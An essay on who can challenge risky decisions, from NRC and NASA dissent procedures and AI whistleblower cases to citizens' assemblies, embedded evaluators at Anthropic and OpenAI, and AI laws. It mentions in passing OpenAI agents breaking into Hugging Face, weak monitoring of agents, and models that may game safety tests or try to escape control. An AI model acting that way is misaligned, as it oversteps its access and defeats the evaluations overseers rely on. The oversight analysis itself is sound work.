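Since around 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power stations, has let any employee file a "differing professional opinion", a written explanation of why they think an agency position is wrong. A manager appoints a panel, usually of three people who did not work on the matter, and the employee can suggest one of them. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to the agency's top official below the commissioners. Agency policy forbids retaliation, and a federal law protects nuclear workers who report safety problems.

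Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon power station in California, used this procedure in 2013. New studies suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and he argued that it should shut until its owner proved it safe. The panel disagreed because it thought earlier analysis of a larger fault already covered the danger. The agency rejected his appeal in 2014.

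Peck got a written answer from people who had studied the question, which is more than most dissenters get. But everyone who judged the objection worked for the agency whose position Peck had challenged. In 2016, seven of the commission's electrical engineers petitioned it as private citizens, under a procedure meant for the public, to make power stations fix an electrical fault that could disable safety equipment. They presumably expected a petition to achieve more than an internal objection.

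NASA, the US space agency, changed its arrangements after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the damage from military satellites or telescopes, but managers cancelled the request. Without the photographs, the engineers could not prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The accident investigators found that the engineers had been expected to prove this, when managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

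The investigators recommended a technical authority that was funded independently of the shuttle programme and not responsible for its schedule. NASA eventually gave its engineering and safety staff a separate chain of command. If an engineer and a programme manager disagree, their cases now go up the two chains in parallel, if necessary as far as the head of the agency. The objector's main protection is that the programme manager does not control their career.

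In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety refused to approve the next shuttle launch, because foam might again break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait in the space station for rescue. The two objectors accepted that this protected the crew and did not take the matter further. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely.

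One safe flight is almost no evidence about who was right. But the objection reached the person in charge in full, and he had to answer it openly, whereas in 2003 the engineers' worries had barely reached the managers who could have acted on them. NASA's system therefore does a lot to get bad news to the top, but much less to guard against a boss who hears the news and judges it wrongly.

### Protecting AI whistleblowers

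In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead writer of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. This put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the story. For someone in that position, even a 3 per cent chance of losing the shares means an expected loss of about $60,000 for speaking out.

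Ordinary American whistleblower law gives little help to AI workers who dissent. Sayidali and colleagues explain that it protects people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers are still legal. Retaliation is also hard to prove. They describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. When they wrote in August, members of Congress had proposed federal protection for AI workers, but Congress had not passed it.

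California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who have good reason to believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no other law. They can report the danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report. An employee who is punished for reporting can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

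The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team who comes across a problem may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames this on late amendments, which also weakened other safeguards. A court can decide whether a company punished someone unfairly, but nobody outside the company has to decide whether the warning was correct. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, but that again protects people who report lawbreaking.

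### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not give details. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026),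 OpenAI suspected them of passing model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It had reason to be nervous, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

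The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says the company told him, in conversation and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang was told that she had opened an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. It says Wang had been given access to the recruiting inbox and had asked for that access to be removed, then opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter says senior people at OpenAI supported this work and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

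The public evidence does not settle which account is right, and both could be partly right. People who discuss sensitive work often use disappearing messages as a precaution, but someone leaking designs would use them too, and the deleted messages could have cleared an innocent person. If the three did leak designs, OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, whatever their motives. A company can't let each employee decide alone which secrets are safe to share, just as it is dangerous to let each of many laboratories decide alone whether to publish, and for the same reason. But a company can enforce a vague rule mainly against people it finds inconvenient.

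OpenAI investigated the three researchers, judged them and punished them. Korbak and colleagues say rumours tied them to a leaked board-level memo that nobody at the company had asked them about. Their letter went to bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI, which are part of the company's own structure. On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what they had shared and with whom. The researchers say they were doing their jobs, which may leave them with less legal protection, because California's AI law does not cover messages to an outside researcher. An independent arbitrator could read the surviving messages in confidence and say whether any designs had got out.

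Whichever account is true, the staff who remain have to guess what they may say. The three ask OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That would take the company very little effort, and it would make a deserved dismissal much easier to defend in future.

The same letter from Congress cites a report that two other employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Constantin, they said OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and executives answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, better protection against dismissal would not have helped, because the two had already spoken up and needed someone who could delay the tests.

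### Cremer's reforms for effective altruism

Effective altruists try to work out which ways of giving money and which careers do the most good, and their movement has paid for much of the research on risks from AI. Carla Zoe Cremer, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, thought the movement left too much to a few leaders and donors. In *EA Structural Reforms*, a draft that went first to the movement's funders, she divided her proposals into those she was fairly sure of and those that needed more study.

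Her first group included legal, financial and social support for whistleblowers, and public lists of each organisation's funders and each grant-maker's conflicts of interest. Organisations would halve their reliance on the movement's own donors within five years. Once a year, everyone could raise concerns about the central organisations and vote on those concerns, and one of those organisations would promise beforehand to address the most pressing. Groups that included subject experts would make funding decisions together. The second group included a red team, full access for good journalists, and a separately run foundation to investigate the movement, with a guaranteed minimum budget.

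In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the movement's largest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Some effective altruists and several journalists thought the collapse had vindicated Cremer.

Others replied on the movement's online forum that her reforms would not have prevented the fraud at FTX, because it took place inside a financial company and a scheme for charity staff would not have covered it. FTX employees who knew about the fraud already had legal protection if they reported it, and could have earned 10 to 30 per cent of any penalties that American regulators collected. Only a handful of people seem to have known. Critics also pointed out that a charity with four employees hardly needs a formal whistleblowing procedure, and that FTX's own foundation had let more people decide how to hand out its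 money than other donors did.

Cremer, posting as CarlaZoeC, agreed that FTX did not prove her proposals right. She called them standard protections against misconduct in large organisations and said she did not want every small charity to adopt all of them. She thought the protections would have made harm less likely, but not impossible. Press reports suggested that some leaders had been warned about Bankman-Fried, and that some organisations had turned down his money without saying why. People who made plans around an FTX grant would have wanted to know that. By her account, she offered to advise on experiments with shared funding decisions, the leader she had met replied that he was busy and would pass her message to his team, and she heard nothing more.

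The critics are right about the fraud, since it is very hard to see how a list of funders on a charity's website would have exposed what Bankman-Fried was doing with his customers' deposits. But Cremer has the better case about the movement's heavy dependence on him, which was a separate mistake. A charity that gets half its income from one donor loses that half if the donor fails, whether or not anyone could have detected the fraud. A public place to raise worries might also have brought scattered warnings together, though people afraid of losing grants might not have used it.

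Finding other donors was harder than Cremer's five-year target suggests, because a few very rich people held most of the money on offer. No one has shown that groups would choose better grants than the existing committees. In a draft, Cremer proposed testing this before changing anything important. Funders would let groups hand out small sums in different ways, in a field where mistakes do little harm. Meanwhile, a random sample of members would examine the decisions of one existing committee. If the committee disagreed with the sample, it would have to defend its choices to people it had not picked.

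## What can panels of ordinary citizens contribute?

Cremer wanted a random sample of effective altruists to examine the decisions of one of their committees. In *Democratising Risk*, she and Luke Kemp propose something similar for society as a whole. Researchers would have to submit the policies they recommend for reducing catastrophic risks to deliberative assemblies, in which citizens study a question together before giving a verdict. A wider pool of ordinary people would then have to approve the policies, because they are the ones who will bear the risk.

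### Three reasons to ask the public

Cremer and Kemp argue that avoiding extinction and choosing a long-term future are shared projects, so excluding some people's views requires a compelling reason. They think the study of existential risk currently excludes most people. Its main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and some of its most influential writers are transhumanists, who want technology to take people beyond their biological limits. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent were men.

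Their second reason is that diverse groups reason better than small elites. This claim relies heavily on Hong and Page's theorem and Landemore's use of it, neither of which supports such a general rule.

Their third reason is that citizens make extreme measures less likely. Bostrom has argued that if the future could hold enough people, even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. Cremer and Kemp think a group of ordinary citizens would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people because of such a calculation. They add that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and that surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons.

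Most of that evidence concerns elected governments and opinion polls, which differ greatly from a panel chosen by lot. Public caution can also block technology that should go ahead. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people think the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A public that keeps coal stations because it fears reactors may be choosing the greater danger. The argument from a common project is stronger because it holds even if citizens reason no better than experts.

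### How a panel works

The organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite thousands of people at random, then draw the members by lot from those who accept. They weight the draw so that the panel resembles the population in age, sex and education. Members hear briefings, question experts, talk in small groups and agree on recommendations. The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* counts 733 exercises of this general kind between 1979 and 2023. The number of permanent arrangements for holding them rose from 22 to 41 between 2020 and 2023.

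Denmark developed a smaller version, the consensus conference. Its parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to inform politicians and the public about new technology. *The Danish Consensus Conference* describes a format in which 12 to 16 citizens spend two weekends preparing and then question experts at a public conference. The citizens write a joint document for politicians and the press, and are meant to reach agreement through discussion rather than majority vote.

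Small panels easily leave some groups out, a weakness that Involve's *Consensus conference* also notes. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, a random panel of 15 will include none of its members 46 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁵). For a panel of 40, the figure is 13 per cent.

### Who sets the question?

In Denmark, the Board of Technology's governors chose the subjects. They picked six projects for 2002 from 172 suggestions, according to Heierbacher in *The Danish Board of Technology*. For each conference, a planning committee of six to eight experts approved the briefing material and listed possible witnesses. The citizens wrote their own questions and chose witnesses from the list. They could therefore challenge almost anything an expert told them, but they couldn't choose a different subject and were unlikely to hear from anyone the committee had left off the list.

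In *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) studied a May 2003 conference at which citizens considered whether governments should use environmental economics, which puts a money value on things like clean air. The Danish government had already committed itself to the method. The briefing material opened with the assumption that the method's influence would grow, and the organisers asked about its strengths and weaknesses to avoid an argument for or against. The citizens accepted the method as useful, provided that economists always stated their uncertainties and left ethical questions to others. Blok thinks the framing helped produce this answer, since rejecting the method outright would have seemed naive.

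The citizens still found an important disagreement among economists about the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts if it comes later. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit worth £1 million in a century's time counts as about £52,000 today, while at zero it counts in full. A sociologist among the 19 experts suggested setting the rate at zero, and the economists' replies exposed how much they disagreed, which the citizens put in their report. The choice of witnesses mattered a great deal, because the citizens needed a rival expert to show them that a technical-looking number depended on a judgement about future generations.

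*The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares two 1998 conferences, a Swiss one on electricity and a French one on genetically modified food. It finds that how democratic such an event is depends heavily on how the organisers first frame the issue.

Genus and Stirling make the broader criticism that officials often design public participation to reinforce a choice they have already made, while the main commitments happen earlier and elsewhere. A panel that discusses how to introduce a technology may never get to ask whether to introduce it. Genus and Stirling therefore want governments to respond also to people who turn up uninvited, and to explore disagreement instead of trying to engineer consensus. The farmers who opposed Minnesota's power line were uninvited, and they could ask whether the state needed the electricity, which the governor's science court would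 not have considered.

Companies can frame a question in the same way. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft and several other firms worked with Stanford University to consult 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. These are reasonable questions for a company designing a product, but they presuppose that the product will exist.

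### Forty people in Lausanne

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it in unusual detail. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who filled in a questionnaire, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them by weighted lottery.

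Only about 2.5 per cent of the people who received a letter volunteered. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. The lottery partly corrected for this, bringing the share with a university-level education down from 49 to 37.5 per cent. It could not correct for traits the questionnaire didn't measure, such as having free weekends or liking meetings.

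The members spent the first weekend learning about AI and choosing issues, and the second writing 20 proposals. These included a federal AI office, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical standards, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. In the earlier questionnaire, 63 per cent of respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members' opening statement calls for limits on AI systems that decide for themselves, but none of the proposals deals specifically with losing control of AI.

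The organisers' influence is hard to judge. EPFL's AI centre helped to pay for the event, and a professor from the centre gave the introductory talk and spoke again the next day. The members then asked the government for lasting funds for AI research, naming EPFL among the examples. The centre's involvement may have influenced that request, or the request may simply reflect what people already thought. Before the assembly, 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people who have heard only one selection of experts cannot easily tell who was missing.

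A smaller exercise took place in Ireland the year before, when a group representing patients' organisations and the health industry assembled 24 people to discuss AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the participants made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation.

### Does discussion change people's minds?

Taking part in a panel usually changes people's views, at least for a while. The 39 members who filled in a questionnaire at the end of the Swiss assembly reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. Cremer and Kemp cite research in which people who studied a danger such as climate change often became more worried and more ready to act. Both findings are plausible, since learning more about a subject can reasonably make people either more or less afraid of it. But the Swiss questionnaire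 can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the talks, or of anything members read between the two weekends.

Researchers who run deliberative polls question a random sample before and after a discussion and compare it with a control group that doesn't take part. In 2019 James Fishkin, who devised the method, and colleagues gathered about 500 American voters for a long weekend. Supporters of the two main parties moved closer on many of the most divisive proposals, while the control group changed much less. In October 2025 Stanford researchers used the same design for a deliberation on Colorado's law on automated decisions, with 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

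A control group can show whether an event changed opinions but not whether the briefing was fair, because everyone who attended heard the same one. Organisers could test the briefing's fairness by running two panels on the same question, letting the companies choose the experts for one and their critics choose the experts for the other. If both panels reached the same verdict, it would be much harder to dismiss.

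### Do governments follow the advice?

Panels of ordinary citizens sometimes influence what parliaments decide. In 1987 a Danish panel considered gene technology in industry and agriculture, and parliament afterwards decided not to fund work on animals in a gene technology research programme. Another Danish panel objected strongly to making job applicants take blood tests, and parliament banned the practice in 1992, partly because of the panel's meeting, known as a consensus conference. Danish politicians were nevertheless sceptical. A European study that Heierbacher describes found that three quarters of members of parliament knew about consensus conferences, but only 13 per cent of those members thought they sometimes led to debates, laws or other parliamentary action. Reports often arrived years before parliament took up an issue or a few months after it had decided. The parliamentary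 group on environmental policy never discussed the report of a 2003 panel.

Promising in advance to act on a panel's proposals does not always help. President Macron told a French assembly of 150 citizens that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter". When they produced 149 in 2020, he immediately rejected three, and his government later weakened or dropped many others.

Ireland has done better by adding a public vote. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee examined the recommendation, and in May 2018 about two thirds of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. This process is close to Cremer and Kemp's proposal, since a small group studies the question and a much larger one decides. The public vote also answers a fair objection to giving panels binding power, that nobody elected their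 members or can vote them out. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, similarly concluded that panels should assist elected bodies, not replace them.

A referendum is too expensive for most decisions about technology. A government could instead promise that within, say, three months it will either accept each recommendation from a citizens' panel or publish its reasons for refusing. It could then call the panel back to question the minister. The minister would still decide, but ignoring the panel would be politically damaging.

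### Judging facts and judging risks

Critics doubt that people chosen by lot can understand an engineered virus or a frontier AI system after a few days of talks, and on questions of fact the critics are largely right. Forty citizens are a poor substitute for virologists for estimating whether a virus could escape. If the citizens voted on the answer, they would mostly be choosing which expert to believe.

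Citizen panels can help decide which risks are acceptable, because experts have no special authority on questions of value. Panel members need to understand what could happen and how likely it is, but they can take the probabilities from people with a good record of estimating them.

Suppose a panel considers when a government should withdraw an AI model that criminals might use to attack hospitals. Members hear from hospital staff and from businesses that depend on the model, and conclude that an attack would be 50 times as bad as the withdrawal. By that judgement, the government should withdraw the model if doing so has more than a 2 per cent (1/50) chance of preventing an attack. Forecasters can estimate that chance. An official who withdraws the model when the estimate is 0.1 per cent, or leaves it on sale when the estimate is 20 per cent, has to explain why.

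The members would probably disagree about the ratio, and the panel should publish the range of their answers as well as the average. The organisers would also have to ask the question in several ways, because people give very different answers about small risks when the wording changes. The line between facts and values isn't always clear, as the Danish economists' discount rate showed, so a panel needs experts who disagree with each other and the right to call experts the organisers did not suggest.

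Panels are also slow. RTÉ reported that an Irish parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report. On 9 June 2026, the committee's vice-chair was still asking the government to set one up, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 the same day, and the US government restricted it and then lifted the restrictions within three weeks, too short a time for any assembly to meet.

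A government can ask people what risks they will accept before a crisis begins. A panel could set thresholds for withdrawing AI models and review them every two years, as the models and their uses change. In an emergency, officials would then only have to forecast the risks. They could still act within hours, and anyone could check afterwards whether they had applied the thresholds that the public had helped to set.

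## Who can challenge an AI company's judgement of its own systems?

A citizens' panel could help to set danger thresholds for AI models, but at present AI companies set their own. Each company lists the abilities it would consider dangerous, tests its models for them and judges the results. It then decides which safeguards are enough and when to release a model. OpenAI, for example, describes tests by outside laboratories as a supplement to the evaluations it runs under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework.

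A borderline case at Anthropic in summer 2026 shows how much is left to the company, which had set its own early warning threshold, collected the evidence and decided how much of it to publish. In August the company reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. The speed matters because outsiders have less time to find problems if each model arrives sooner after the last. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered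 it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### Outside evaluators before autumn 2026

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. The safety laboratory Apollo Research argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Its essay *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a company may use a model internally long before selling it, and that the danger depends on the company's controls as well as on the model.

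Evaluators sometimes also reviewed a company's written argument that a model was safe. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the release. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Anthropic had decided to release the model months earlier, so the review improved the argument without affecting that decision.

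Anthropic also had a lot of control over what such reviewers could publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under an older agreement that let the company veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but while a company holds a veto, people who read only the published reviews cannot tell whether it has blocked a more critical one.

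### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the terms that October. Six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

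METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, published on 5 November, gives some idea of what evaluators can learn this way. The work began before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. The team concluded, though not unanimously, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

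Outsiders can't check METR's conclusions well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories develop AI faster. That is a fair reason, since faster development is part of what worries METR. Anthropic could still let a second team, picked by somebody else and using different methods, read the redacted evidence and say whether it agrees with METR.

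Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks public evidence is especially important while the science of measuring AI risk is young. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A model may also do well on a safety test because it learned in training to game that test. Cotra therefore argues that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature.

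Critics also doubt METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, and quotes its admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the rules for accountants, and adds that it has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away whatever authority it has.

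In both its May and November reviews, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the company's own safety case, which is some evidence against the charge of bias. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic lets METR stay because it promised to, but no law requires it to keep that promise, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used Anthropic's models free of charge. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said it would be better to fund such work from a common pool or from government.

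### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, and the research firms Goodfire and Transluce. Their access at OpenAI is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. The table compares three of the arrangements. The terms for the two at OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

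| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk teams | Agreed models, records and staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company may have removed | Material in narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
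| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | What it asked for, and what OpenAI refused |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive a complete version of the findings, so its members would know more than the public about the models that outsiders are least able to test. The committee can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

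Apollo Research may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks only two of them can really talk to employees. Evaluators need to, she says, because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it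 expects to deepen the relationships over time.

METR's work at OpenAI covers a narrower subject but gives the evaluators more freedom. They will examine misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and can set their own priorities within that run. METR had already reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its agents. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, a role Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Goodfire's help may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little means of challenging the company.

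OpenAI may also ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal if an evaluator found a serious fault in a model already on sale, though it matters little for a study of long-term trends. METR published its November assessment of Anthropic a week after finishing the work, but its review of Anthropic's July models still came out nearly four months after the date it covered.

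These agreements mainly give evaluators access to evidence. They also give evaluators a right to object, but only as long as the company keeps inviting them. The evaluators reach their own verdicts, but the company still decides whether to release the model and has no duty to change anything if they disagree. A company that ignored a published warning would risk embarrassment, and perhaps lawsuits if the warning came true. Evaluators therefore have some influence over a company that cares about its reputation, but much less over one that is set on beating its competitors.

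### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and outside audits, and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

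The accord isn't legally binding, though the White House has considered giving it legal force. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later, by 31 January 2027. Having auditors start before the standards are due could help if their experience improves the standards. But a company that chooses its auditor before the standards exist can also choose one likely to interpret them generously.

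An auditor hired under the accord can tell the board that a safeguard is inadequate. No official has promised to act on that finding, and the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release.

### What the law requires

| Law | In force | Can officials use it to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Since January 2026 | No, but the state can seek fines |
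| New York's RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | No, but the state can seek fines |
| The European Union's AI Act | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models, with enforcement a year later | Yes, within the EU |
| US export controls | Yes | Yes, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 |

California's SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest of them, with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and the largest must include the results of their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. All covered developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek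 a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require an outside audit, and it lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable.

A company that publishes a safety plan gives critics something to hold it to, and it now risks a fine if it breaks the plan. But it also has a reason to promise less, because a company that promises to pause at a certain danger level is easier to punish than a rival that promises only to "consider further measures".

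The computing threshold may already be out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These models included some of the most capable of their time. If Kaplan is right, California's duty to report on each new frontier model appears not to cover them, though Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. The threshold could fail in the same way as the one in California's vetoed 2024 bill, because companies keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing.

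The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's law. Companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The ban would have given a court the final decision on whether a release was reasonable, but it would also have left companies unsure what the court would accept.

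The EU's AI Act comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the European Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model, appoint outside experts to evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

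Here the objectors, the judge and the developer are different bodies, and a successful objection has consequences. But the European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and one office will need enough specialists to argue with several of the world's richest companies. A company can also keep a model out of Europe and release it elsewhere. The Commission has the most power when losing European customers would cost the company more than fixing the model.

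### Private certifiers

A pending bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would bring licensed private verifiers into American federal law. Dean Ball, an analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, argued for a similar system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Ball proposes that a government body license private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that passed regular checks would gain protection from lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had behaved recklessly or deceitfully. Ball thinks specialised private bodies could hire better experts than a government agency and revise their standards faster. He also worries that, without such a system, judges and juries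 would make AI policy one lawsuit at a time, after harm had occurred and without much technical knowledge.

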